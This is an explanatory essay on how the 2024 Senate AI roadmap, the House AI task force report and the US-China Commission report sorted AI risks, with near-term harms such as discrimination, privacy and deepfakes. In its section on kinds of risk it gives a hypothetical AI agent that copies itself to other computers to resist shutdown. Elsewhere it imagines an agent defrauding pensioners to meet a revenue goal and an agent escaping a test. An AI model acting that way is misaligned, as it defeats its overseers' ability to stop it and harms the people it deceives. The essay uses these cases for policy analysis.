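# How US congressional AI reports of 2024 classified AI risks

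## The three documents and the bodies that wrote them

In 2024 three groups sent the United States Congress written advice on artificial intelligence (AI). Four senators published a policy roadmap (the Senate roadmap) on 15 May. A standing commission on trade and security relations with China published its annual report on 19 November, and a task force of the House of Representatives published its report (the House report) on 17 December. All three groups were bipartisan and wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI, but they differed considerably over its risks.

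The documents differ most over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all intellectual tasks. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) encouraged committees to define AGI, estimate its likelihood and assess the size of its risks. Six months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made its first recommendation that Congress fund a race for AGI through a "Manhattan Project-like program", modeled on the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The difference comes partly from who sat on the two bodies and what each had to report on.

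### Authors and mandates

The Senate roadmap had the fewest authors and the least formal origin. Schumer, a New York Democrat, told the Senate in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap* that he had convened the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group himself, as majority leader. He brought in another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four set their own task. Each Senate committee writes bills on its own subject, such as the armed forces or commerce, and AI does not fall neatly within any of them. The group therefore meant to complement the committees' work by bringing experts before the whole Senate.

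House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the task force in February 2024 and appointed twelve members each, drawn from 20 House committees. Two Californians led it, the Republican Jay Obernolte as chair and the Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. The membership list in the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024) ranges from Darrell Issa on the right to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left. Its brief was to explore how Congress could keep the country in the lead on AI and to consider what guardrails might be appropriate against "current and emerging threats". This did not exclude any kind of risk, near or remote. But such a mixed group had to find wording that all its members could sign, and Lieu remarked that consensus on something so complex had not come easily.

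The members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission are not legislators, and a statute defines what they study. Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to "monitor, investigate, and report" on what trade and economic ties with China mean for American national security. According to its charter, the party leaders in the two chambers choose three members each, twelve in all, for terms of about two years. Members must have expertise in national security and in US-China relations.

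The charter also lists eleven subjects that every annual report must cover, including China's part in the spread of weapons of mass destruction, its military planning and cyber operations, and the safety of the food and drugs it exports. AI is not on the list, so the Commission covers it as a security issue in trade and technology transfer. That gives the Commission plenty of room to write about Chinese chips or Chinese military software, but almost none to write about an American bank whose lending software wrongly rejects applicants, however serious that problem might be.

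### Length, form and legal weight

The Senate roadmap is only 31 pages long, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024), and several of those pages just list the experts the senators had heard. Most of its items open with some version of "encourages the relevant committees to" and a verb such as consider, explore or investigate. The senators were firmer on money. They wanted federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year, a figure they took from an earlier federal commission on AI and national security. They also backed a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" outright. The wording on testing powerful models is looser. It recommends that committees develop a framework for deciding when a model would need evaluation before release, which a committee could do by producing only a study.

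The House report is many times longer, though accounts of its length differ. Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, gave 253 pages, while Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, gave 273. The lower count most likely leaves out front matter or appendices. The report has 15 chapters and 66 key findings, but sources disagree on the number of recommendations. The standards body ANSI, in *House AI Task Force Report Offers Recommendations for AI Policy* (2024), counted 85, while Iyer and Hendrix quoted 89. The report itself gives both numbers, 85 in the opening letter and 89 in the introduction, and neither is clearly the right one.

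AI takes up much less of the Commission report. One of its ten chapters deals with competition in emerging technologies, while others cover the Middle East, Hong Kong, Taiwan and unsafe consumer goods. The commissioners made 32 recommendations and marked ten as the most important. The recommendations are blunter than the senators' suggestions. The first of the ten is that Congress "establish and fund" the AGI programme. The second would end the rule that lets goods worth less than $800 enter the country duty-free, which mattered mainly for parcels ordered online.

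None of the three documents is law. The Senate did not adopt the roadmap, and Schumer presented it as a foundation for the chairs and senior members of committees. "It's the committees that do the legislating," he told the chamber. He hoped for piecemeal legislation by the end of the year, and Miller and colleagues quoted him as ruling out a wait for "one huge comprehensive plan". Lieu similarly described the House report as "only the first step". The Commission's charter requires it to recommend action to Congress or the President, but does not require either to reply.

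All 12 commissioners, chosen by the leaders of both parties, voted to approve the Commission's report, which gives it some weight that the senators' report lacked. But the law requires the leaders to pick people who know national security and China, so the vote is evidence of agreement among specialists in the US-China rivalry. It is weaker evidence of what a broader group, with machine-learning researchers or civil rights lawyers in it, would have thought of a race to AGI.

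The two later documents came out near the end of the 118th Congress, which ended in the first days of January 2025. Bills that had not passed by then would have to start again in the next Congress. NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* reported that the House had only a few legislative days left, that quick action was unlikely, and that the task force's chair did not yet know whether it would continue. Republicans had also won the Senate in November, so Schumer was about to lose the post from which he had convened his group.

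The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, by contrast, has to report to Congress every year by 1 December. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026, has a chapter on China's bid to control the "AI stack", the layers of technology that run from chips up to trained models. Of the three views of AI that reached Congress in 2024, only the one centred on China has a permanent body behind it.

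### Four kinds of risk

Researchers often sort AI risks by how the harm comes about. The three documents organize risks in their own ways, but the researchers' terms make it possible to compare them.

*Misuse* is harm that a person or state causes on purpose with AI. A scammer who clones a young man's voice to ask his grandmother for bail money is misusing AI, even though the system works as its makers intended.

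An *accident* is harm from a system that fails or behaves in ways nobody intended. For example, software that ranks a hospital's emergency patients might put a woman with a heart attack at the back of the queue because it learned from records in which women's heart attacks rarely appear. Nobody meant to harm her, and better testing might have caught the fault.

*Structural risk* comes from the way AI changes competition, power or institutions. It is harder to picture because no single person or failure is to blame. For example, two rival armies might each install software that detects incoming missiles, and each might then cut the time its officers have to check an alarm because the other side has done so. Even if every decision is defensible and all the equipment works, the two countries are now more likely to start a war by mistake.

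*Loss of control* occurs when AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and are hard to stop. For example, a company might set an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to keep a service running at all costs. When engineers try to shut the agent down, it copies itself to rented computers elsewhere, and they cannot find all the copies. This begins like an accident, but the usual remedy of switching the machine off and repairing it no longer works. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026), which summarises an expert discussion, similarly describes systems that pursue the wrong objectives in ways that are "difficult to detect or interrupt". It lists that danger alongside the spread of weapons of mass destruction and destabilising military uses of AI.

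These kinds of risk overlap. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that treats catastrophe as the likely default, lists four sources of catastrophic risk: failure to control powerful AI, misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in, in which AI helps make a tyranny permanent. The first two match the terms above. War between great powers is mostly structural. Lock-in could be misuse or structural, since a dictator who uses AI to crush all opposition is plainly misusing it, but no one is obviously to blame if power slowly shifts to whoever owns the most computers. For most purposes, it is enough to ask what would have prevented the harm. Police work and limits on access help against misuse, and testing and liability help against accidents. Structural risk usually requires rules or agreements that bind several competitors at once, and loss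 of control usually requires safeguards in place before the system runs.

Two more terms apply to all four kinds. *CBRN* stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; a radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. An *open model* is one whose parameters, the numbers learned in training, are public, so anyone can run and alter it. Its developer cannot recall it once people have downloaded it. The senators treated openness as a matter of degree, with a range of release choices between fully closed and fully open.

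### Why the sorting matters

How a legislature classifies a risk can determine who works on it. When Schumer presented the roadmap, he listed the committees already working on AI: Rules on elections, Commerce on innovation, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on AI in the federal workforce, and Armed Services on the military. The Rules Committee was voting on three election bills that same day, so fake recordings of candidates already had a committee and draft laws to address them. The roadmap puts the use of the same software to steal a pensioner's savings under a different heading, where the senators encouraged unnamed "relevant committees" to explore ways of deterring fraud.

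The classification of a risk also affects which agencies handle it and where money goes. For CBRN threats that AI makes worse, the senators supported funding for work by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Energy. For general testing of AI systems, they looked to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency in the Department of Commerce that then housed the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Treating a model's output about dangerous germs as a weapons problem rather than a testing problem thus affects which officials examine it, what classified information they may see and whom they can compel to act.

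Putting a risk under a heading does not ensure action on it, because committees compete for popular subjects, and a risk that belongs to several of them can stall as easily as one that belongs to none. But Schumer's list named no committee for an AI system that its own developers could not stop. He added that the list went on, so the omission may mean little, but any committee that wanted the subject would first have had to argue that it fell within its jurisdiction.

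## How each body gathered its evidence and sorted the risks

The senators held eight meetings with experts in the autumn of 2023, each on a different subject. The Senate roadmap uses the titles of those meetings as its headings, in the same order. The House task force instead wrote general tests for deciding how Congress should treat a problem. The Commission went through a list of technologies and compared American and Chinese progress in each.

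### Nine forums and eight headings

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group began with three briefings for Senate colleagues in the summer of 2023, the last one classified. It then held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. The group listed the more than 150 participants and summarised each discussion in a paragraph.

| Date in 2023 | Forum | People listed | Main points in the senators' summary |
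|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Inaugural Forum | 31 | Government should foster innovation and set guardrails |
| 24 October | Supporting U.S. Innovation in AI | 21 | Federal research spending should rise steeply |
| 1 November | AI and the Workforce | 15 | AI could affect every sector, but nobody knows how fast |
| 1 November | High Impact Uses of AI | 16 | Effects on lending, housing and health care are already here |
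| 8 November | Elections and Democracy | 18 | Deepfakes and chatbots can mislead voters, perhaps most in local elections |
| 8 November | Privacy and Liability | 16 | Opaque systems make it hard to say who is liable for harm |
| 29 November | Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, and Copyright | 19 | Users need to understand outputs; creators face unauthorized digital replicas |
| 6 December | Safeguarding Against AI Risks | 17 | Opinions on catastrophic risk differ widely; more research would help |
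| 6 December | National Security | 21 | The United States must stay ahead of its adversaries |

Every forum has its own heading in the roadmap except the inaugural one, which was a general discussion. This arrangement suits a series of meetings, but it sorts risks rather untidily. Fraud and fake intimate images appear under High Impact Uses of AI, where the senators encouraged committees to find ways of stopping them, and again under the heading that includes copyright, as reasons to protect a person's voice and likeness. The senators discussed biological weapons under National Security but put the money for countering them under innovation.

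The senators were also looking for "areas of consensus", so a risk that divided the experts was likely to end up as a request for further study. The effect of consensus is clearest in funding. Everyone at the innovation forum supported federal AI research spending of at least $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026, and the last figure became one of the firmest items in the roadmap. But agreement among the experts does not explain every recommendation. The senators backed a federal privacy law without reservation, although only "some participants" in the privacy forum favoured a national standard for data privacy, according to the forum's summary.

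Outsiders can check only part of this evidence. Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) describes the forums as "closed-door sessions", and the senators wanted the experts to challenge one another candidly. Participants could submit written statements of up to five pages beforehand. Those statements show what people brought to the meetings, but readers depend mostly on the senators' short summaries to learn how the arguments went.

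Despite the wide consultation behind the Senate roadmap, the reactions that Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected the day after its publication, in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, were largely hostile. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, who had attended the inaugural forum, was among those who welcomed it.

### The forum on "doomsday scenarios"

One forum changed its name between the meeting and the roadmap. On 5 December 2023, Axios reported the title of the next day's session as "Risk, Alignment & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", and several participants used the same title in their written statements. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its designers intend. The May 2024 roadmap calls the forum "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" and does not mention the change.

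The senators kept more of the forum's subject than of its title. Their summary still describes a discussion of long-term risks and of how to "prevent doomsday scenarios". The roadmap's introduction includes such scenarios among the concerns that brought the four senators together, though its headings give no sign that anyone had discussed the end of civilization. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, introduced the forum in the same terms and gave its first hour to long-term risks and its second to possible solutions. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* describes the forum more mildly, as being about AI's risks and how to mitigate them so as to "maximize the benefits".

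The seventeen participants came from varied backgrounds. OpenAI sent its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, and Anthropic sent a co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell attended, as did the investor Martin Casado, the head of the robot maker Boston Dynamics and a representative of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation.

Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took the bleakest position. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. He said the approach of the last fifty years would not work for such systems. Much safety regulation relies on learning from failure. After a product hurts someone, investigators find the cause and the maker corrects it. If Bourgon is right about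 loss of control, people may be unable to make that correction.

Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, disagreed. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), she called claims that AI developers were "playing God" misleading. In her view, policymakers should stay clear-eyed about grandiose and uncertain claims, since people have often announced that a new technology gave humanity a power beyond its control. This history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but a weaker reason to expect the next alarm to be false, because nobody could have survived to record a case in which the worst prediction came true.

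Other statements drew on existing research. Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, described the work of her institute, Data & Society, as empirical research into the social implications of AI. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) drew partly on testimony Russell had given to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that July, months before the forum.

Schumer came away fairly reassured, telling reporters that the panelists had taken a calmer approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he thought everyone could agree that AI, if left unchecked, posed "both immediate and long-term risks". The roadmap's summary records more disagreement. Some participants were very optimistic, while others were "quite concerned" that AI systems could cause severe harm. Several argued that work on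 present harms would build the standing and infrastructure needed to address later ones. That seems likely for things such as testing laboratories and trained inspectors, but it is less clear that experience with biased lending software would help anyone stop a system that resists being switched off.

Under the new title, the senators wrote less about particular dangers than about how to decide which AI systems need scrutiny. The experts had proposed several methods, including classifying systems by use or by technical size, such as the amount of computation or the number of parameters. The senators preferred to classify them by capabilities.

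Whether a rule classifies models by size, use or capabilities affects which ones it covers. Imagine a small model that can design a working nerve agent and an enormous one that can only translate weather reports. A rule based on size would cover the translator and miss the chemistry model. A rule based on use might treat the chemistry model as an ordinary laboratory tool, because most of its customers would be ordinary laboratories. A rule based on capabilities would cover it if there were a reliable test for the dangerous skill. The senators knew that such tests might not exist, and suggested that committees explore "proxy metrics" in the meantime. Computation is an obvious candidate for a proxy, so a rule meant to measure capabilities could easily end up measuring size.

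The roadmap also relies mainly on capability to cover harms that have not happened yet. The senators wanted committees to consider short-, medium- and long-term risks, and to update the rules as models and tests improved. In the section "High Impact Uses of AI", however, they favoured case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses. They did not say which approach would apply when a bank builds its lending software on a powerful general model.

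### The House task force's novelty test

The House task force consulted more than 100 experts and arranged its report by policy area. The report has chapters on health care, agriculture, financial services, small business, and education and the workforce. Other chapters cover areas of law that apply across industries, such as privacy, civil rights and intellectual property. The rest cover national security, government's own use of AI, federal and state powers, research and standards, energy, the authenticity of digital content, and open and closed systems.

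Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024) sets out seven principles that unify the task force's approach, beginning with identifying whether an AI issue is novel. An issue may be new because of AI, an old one that AI has changed significantly, or an old one that AI has left much as it was. The answer guides what Congress should do. Fraud against pensioners can illustrate all three.

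Suppose a gang writes fraudulent begging letters and uses a chatbot to correct the spelling. AI has barely changed the problem. Fraud law already covers these letters, so Congress can leave the case to the police and prosecutors who already handle this kind of crime.

If the gang copies a grandson's voice and phones his grandmother for bail money, this is an old issue that AI has changed significantly. Lying to her for money was already a crime, but now she can't trust a voice she has known for twenty years, and the gang can automate the calls. The sensible response is to keep the law of fraud and look for gaps around it, for example by asking whether the company that sold the cloning software has any duty to check whose voice a customer uploads, and whether a bank can delay an unusual transfer without breaking its obligations to the customer.

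AI agents could create a legal problem that may be new. A firm might tell an agent to raise revenue, without mentioning fraud, and the agent might discover that invented family emergencies bring in money and start phoning pensioners. Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, and no employee would have had one. A court might still hold the firm liable on other grounds, such as negligence. If it could not, Congress would need to write a rule about who is responsible for what an agent does.

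The case for the novelty test is that it relies on existing law, under which prosecutors can already charge a gang that uses voice cloning to commit fraud. Congress passes few statutes, and a special offence of "AI fraud" might add little except arguments in court over whether a particular program counts as AI.

Whether a problem is new depends on how one describes it. To a lawyer, the cloned call is ordinary fraud because each element of the offence is the same, but it may be a very different problem for investigators. If twenty callers could reach 2,000 households a day and software can reach 200,000, the police face a hundred times as many attempts under the same statute. The House categories can cover this, since "changed significantly" can include changes of scale. But anyone who asks only whether the conduct is already illegal will misclassify the case and conclude that nothing more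 needs doing.

### Accidents, malice and demonstrable harm

The task force also separated accidental from malicious uses of AI, which is close to the usual distinction between accidents and misuse. The revenue-raising agent fits neither category well. Nobody meant any harm, but the agent did not exactly malfunction either, since it raised revenue as instructed. Structural risks, such as the two armies' hurried checks on missile alarms, fit even less well.

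The task force also separated demonstrable harm from speculative harm and wanted Congress to concentrate on the demonstrable kind. It applied this distinction particularly to open models and synthetic media. Omaar had urged something similar on the senators a year earlier. Rules impose demonstrable costs, for example on a small firm that cannot afford a compliance department. If legislators act on every imaginable harm, they have no obvious place to stop, and large companies may find it useful to describe dangers that only companies their size have the staff to guard against. Requiring evidence gives some protection against this.

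Demanding demonstrated harm works better for frequent harms than for rare ones. Suppose lending software wrongly rejects 1 percent of applicants. A bank that handles 10,000 applications will turn away about 100 people who deserved a loan, and their complaints, together with the bank's records, could reveal the fault within months. Now suppose an AI disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The chance of ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. A legislature that waited for demonstrated harm would probably see none for a decade, just as it would if the danger did not exist. The absence of victims is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for the disaster than for the lending software.

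The scope of the House rule therefore depends on what counts as demonstration. A strict reading requires that somebody has already suffered the harm, while a looser one also accepts a controlled test, such as one in which a model gives testers working help with a step towards a weapon. The looser reading brings the House rule fairly close to the Senate's interest in capabilities. It would still leave out dangers that no current model can produce in a test, including most of those Bourgon was warning about.

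Evidence of harm was also an issue at the Senate's forums. A number of participants in the forum on high-impact uses insisted that the effects were "not hypothetical" and were already happening. People worried about discrimination had reason to welcome a standard based on demonstrable harm, because it gives discriminatory loan denials priority over the risk of AI escaping human control. Many of them thought that was the right order.

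### Regulation by sector

Members of the task force preferred to regulate AI one sector at a time. Route Fifty reported that at the press conference they argued against universal bureaucracies and licensing regimes, under which a developer might need a single regulator's permission to build or sell a system. One member said it would be "foolish to assume that we know enough about AI" to finish regulating it with one big bill. He wanted to divide the work into "bite-sized pieces" and fill the gaps left by existing regulators.

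He also spoke of "contextual risks", which are the best argument for the sectoral approach. The same model can recommend films or drug doses, but a bad dose can kill. Medical regulators already know how to judge evidence about doses, while a new AI agency would have to hire people with the same knowledge or copy the regulators' work. Existing regulators also have inspectors, legal powers and some experience with the companies they supervise.

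General-purpose systems are harder to classify by sector. A single model may draft letters for a bank, summarise records for a hospital and mark essays for a school. If it tends to invent figures, the fault will appear in all three, but each regulator will see only its own cases. The banking regulator can protect the bank's customers by ordering the bank to stop using the model, but it probably cannot order the developer to fix it for the hospital. In a purely sectoral system, no one is responsible for noticing that the three separate complaints have the same cause.

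Some dangers could also arise before any sector uses a model. Thieves might copy its parameters from the developer's computers, or an agent might escape from a test, and a hospital regulator would have no reason to oversee the developer at that stage. The task force's chapters on national security and on open and closed systems apply across industries and could cover parts of this problem. Its chapter on research and standards could help different regulators test models in the same way. These chapters partly address the gap, but someone must still have the power to enforce a shared standard against the developer.

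### The Commission's ranking by technology and rival

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took much of its evidence at public hearings. It held six for its 2024 report and heard 59 witnesses across all its subjects. The chapter with most of its work on AI, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, draws on one of these hearings, held on 1 February 2024.

Commissioners Jacob Helberg and Michael Wessel of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission chaired the hearing. According to the agenda in the commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), the opening panel covered the risks of Chinese information technology in the United States. Its witnesses were a lawyer, the head of a cybersecurity company and an analyst from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology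 (CSET). The next panel was titled "China's Race to Transform its Military Through AI and Quantum". According to CSET's summary of the testimony, which has the same title as the commission's document, another witness covered Chinese investment in AI, the institutions behind its commercial development and how China governs it.

AGI does not appear in the titles of the hearing or those two panels, though witnesses could still have discussed it. The Commission also relied on consultations with experts and on open-source research, meaning research in published material. The chapter's introduction lists all three sources but does not connect the AGI recommendation to any of them, so it does not show who first proposed the programme or what evidence persuaded the commissioners.

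The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had also grown by the time it voted on its report in November. The cover of its hearing transcript lists seven commissioners, but twelve voted for the report. At least five of those who endorsed the AGI programme were therefore not listed as commissioners when the Commission heard this evidence, though they could have read the transcript.

Helberg's remarks at the hearing show why leadership mattered so much to him. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group, quoted him as saying that "parity means the West is losing". He reasoned that China has about four times the American population, so with equal technology it would have four times the economic output and a larger military. This holds only if equal technology would make each Chinese worker as productive as each American one, which it might not, because capital, education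 and institutions also affect output. But anyone who accepts the argument would see even a tie as a national security threat, and would judge the danger by who is ahead.

For each technology in the chapter, the commissioners looked at its commercial and security importance, compared the two countries' abilities, and then examined Chinese policy, spending and military use. They concluded that the countries were "neck-and-neck" overall, with large differences from one technology to another.

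| Technology | Who led, in the Commission's judgement | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips for AI | United States and like-minded countries | China is working hard to catch up |
| Computing power and cloud services | United States | Advanced computing outside China may "leak" into it |
| AI models | United States | Many Chinese efforts, both state-led and ostensibly private |
| Data for AI | Each country has some advantages | China is making more good data available to its developers |
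| Quantum communications | China, at an early stage | Military and competitive effects if the technology matures |
| Other quantum technologies | Apparently the United States | Chinese claims of breakthroughs are hard to confirm |
| Biotechnology | No overall leader named | Chinese firms' access to American data and supply chains |
| Advanced batteries | China | American dependence, and possible threats to the power grid |

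Much of the chapter's evidence concerns China's intentions. The commissioners cited five-year plans, speeches by Xi Jinping and the targets of "Made in China 2025", an industrial programme from 2015, along with a newspaper's claim that China had met or exceeded 86 percent of those targets. A government's plans are better evidence of what it wants than of what it will achieve. The Commission recognised this, noting China's shortage of highly skilled workers, faltering economy and difficulty turning research into important inventions, but it still treated China's ambitions as something to act on in advance. Some of the Commission's concerns would have counted as speculative under the House rule.

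The strongest defence of this approach is that Congress asked for it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cited its mandate in the *Notice of Open Public Hearing* announcing its February hearing. A specialist body that keeps to its mandate leaves other subjects to other people, but it can see things they miss, such as leakage through the cloud. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced chip might rent time on one in another country, without the chip ever entering China. That transaction would not fit easily into a report organized around hospitals, banks and farms.

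Ranking rivals also makes dangers from American systems hard to see. The commissioners wanted Congress to consider restricting or banning Chinese-controlled batteries that support the electrical grid and allow remote servicing or monitoring. The concern is reasonable, because whoever can service a battery remotely may be able to turn it off. But a city could also lose power if an American company installed the same sort of battery and its own AI software misread a surge in demand and disconnected the city. A ranking of rivals would leave out that failure because no rival was involved.

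A race can also be dangerous regardless of who wins. The commissioners warned that Chinese progress could "erode deterrence and stability in the Pacific", which is partly a structural risk. But they attributed it to China's advance, not to what the two governments might do when each fears that the other is about to pull ahead. American progress appears in the ranking only as an advantage.

The Commission listed two specific actions for Congress under the proposed AGI programme. One would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them. The other would have the Secretary of Defense give the project's supplies a "DX rating", a defence procurement label that gives an order top priority. Both would help the United States reach AGI sooner, but neither deals with testing the system or keeping it under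 control.

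## Harms to individuals, workers and elections

The senators and the House task force wrote a good deal about near-term harms, meaning the damage that AI systems already in use do to people. The Commission wrote almost nothing about them. The two congressional groups named many of the same problems but often wanted different responses.

| Harm | Senate heading | What the senators wanted | House chapter | What the task force wanted |
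|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | High Impact Uses of AI | Enforcement of existing law, and new law where committees find gaps | Civil rights and civil liberties | Human review of important decisions, better-equipped regulators |
| Health care errors | High Impact Uses of AI | Consideration of a law with safeguards for patients | Health care | Safety practices, standards for liability |
| Errors in finance | High Impact Uses of AI | A study of gaps in regulation, and a law on data quality | Financial services | Existing consumer protections, more expertise for regulators |
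| Loss of privacy | Privacy and Liability | A comprehensive federal law | Data privacy | Privacy laws that apply to all technologies |
| Fake intimate images | High Impact Uses of AI; the heading that includes copyright | A law on child abuse images, and consideration of laws on other images | Content authenticity; intellectual property | A review of existing law, tools for victims |
| Election deepfakes | Elections and Democracy | Labelling of AI content, help for election offices | None | No separate programme |
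| Job losses | AI and the Workforce | Retraining laws, better statistics, study of displacement | Education and workforce | Mostly training in AI skills |
| Use of copyrighted work | The heading that includes copyright | A review of official reports, possible disclosure of training data | Intellectual property | Clearer law, with much left to the courts for now |

### Discrimination in decisions about people

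The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group started from existing laws. It wanted those on consumer protection and civil rights to apply consistently to developers and the businesses that use their systems. Where a law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, the group thought that an opaque one "may be unacceptable".

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, requires American lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. If a bank's software weighs thousands of variables and nobody at the bank can tell which ones led to a rejection, the bank can't comply, and the applicant doesn't have to prove prejudice. This useful protection requires no new statute, but enforcing it requires a regulator who can examine the bank's software. The senators asked that any new legislation guarantee regulators that access.

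The senators were more cautious about *disparate impact*, the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but harms one group much more than others. Suppose hiring software sends 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants on to an interview. The second rate is 70 percent of the first. American employment regulators have long treated a figure below 80 percent, as a rule of thumb, as a sign of possible discrimination, even if nobody at the firm intended it. The senators wrote only that "some have concerns" about disparate impact. They suggested that committees explore how AI affects parts of the population differently, "both positively and negatively". Two Democrats and two Republicans had to agree on that wording, and their parties have argued about disparate impact for decades.

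The House task force was blunter, warning in a chapter on civil rights and civil liberties that improper use of AI could deprive Americans of their most important rights. It treated flawed outputs as a threat to constitutional rights in particular. This argument applies best to government use of AI, because the Constitution mainly restrains public bodies. The Constitution protects a man whom the police arrest because face recognition software matched him to a photograph of someone else. But a woman whom a private landlord turns away because a screening program gave her another tenant's eviction record has to rely mainly on statutes such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies that sell tenant screening reports to take reasonable care over accuracy.

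The task force's main remedy was to have people review highly consequential decisions and correct the software's mistakes. The senators had earlier asked committees only to evaluate whether there was a need for best practices on automation, including human involvement "at certain stages for some high impact tasks".

Human review can easily become a formality. An official who has to check 200 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. She will probably approve nearly all of them, especially if she has to write an explanation only when she overrules the software. The task force wanted reviewers to look for flaws, which is a better standard than requiring only a signature. Meeting it would use up much of the labour that agencies and companies bought the software to save.

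Both groups also relied on federal agencies to apply existing laws to AI systems, so the protection depends on who runs the agencies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The civil rights statutes did not change, but the rejected applicants in the hiring example could now expect much less help from the federal government.

### Errors in health care and finance

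The senators put medicine in the same section as lending and housing. They wanted committees to consider a law that would support wider use of AI in health care while protecting patients, and another that would give doctors and the public more information about medical AI, including the data used to train it. Disclosure could help with the emergency software that underrates women's heart attacks, because a doctor who knew that few of the training records came from women would have reason to distrust the ranking. But she would still have to notice the problem during a busy shift, so disclosure is a poor substitute for testing the software on women before a hospital buys it.

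The House task force devoted a chapter to health care and discussed liability in more detail. If a doctor follows a wrong recommendation from AI software and a patient dies, the family might sue the doctor, the hospital or the developer. Making doctors bear all the liability would encourage them to ignore the software even when it was right. If developers bore it all, hospitals would have little reason to check that a product suited their own patients. The task force supported work on liability standards. The senators had raised the same question about all AI products, asking whether committees should clarify when developers, businesses that deploy AI and end users are liable for harm.

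Both groups were also interested in what public insurance pays for. Medicare covers so many patients that its payment rules can determine which tools hospitals adopt. Paying for every AI scan, for instance, rewards hospitals for scanning more people, whether or not the scans improve anyone's health.

On finance, the senators backed a bill that would direct a study of gaps in regulation. They also encouraged a law to ensure that financial firms use "accurate and representative data". Such data would prevent some errors, but not all discrimination. A bank's records may accurately show that its loan officers discriminated against Black applicants, and a model trained on those records could repeat the discrimination.

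The task force put more weight on helping financial firms adopt AI, while keeping existing protections for consumers and investors. It wanted regulators to learn more about the technology and Congress to consider *sandboxes*, in which a firm tries out a product under supervision while regulators relax some of their rules. A sandbox can reveal faults before a product reaches millions of people, but its customers may have less protection than everyone else, and they should at least know they are in a trial.

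### Privacy

Privacy is the only subject on which the senators asked for much more than the House task force did. Their preferred federal law would limit how much personal data companies collect, set security standards and rules on consent, give consumers rights over their data, and cover data brokers, which buy and sell it. Such a law would apply to much more than AI. *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, from IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, similarly found few explicit guardrails for AI in the roadmap as a whole, but more interest in broader rules that would also cover AI.

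The House task force found that AI could worsen privacy harms and that Americans had limited recourse for many of them. It recommended that privacy laws be generally applicable and technology-neutral, and that Congress explore ways to share data without exposing people, but it did not endorse a comprehensive privacy law.

Events between May and December probably explain some of the difference. A bipartisan privacy bill was moving through the House when the senators published their roadmap, but in June 2024 Republican leaders objected and a committee cancelled its vote. Two disputes have blocked such bills for years: whether a federal law should override stronger state laws, such as California's, and whether individuals may sue companies or must wait for a regulator to act. The task force needed the signatures of 24 members, so it had good reason to avoid both. The senators could back a federal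 law more easily because their roadmap left both disputes unsettled, which a bill could not do.

### Deepfakes and elections

A *deepfake* is a realistic image, recording or video that AI has made or altered. The senators treated sexual and political deepfakes separately and were firmer about the sexual ones. They wanted legislation to ensure that existing protections cover AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and supported considering laws on intimate images shared without the subject's consent. The House task force covered deepfakes in its chapters on intellectual property and content authenticity. It wanted Congress to counter the growing harm from deepfakes, check which existing laws apply and make sure victims have the tools they need.

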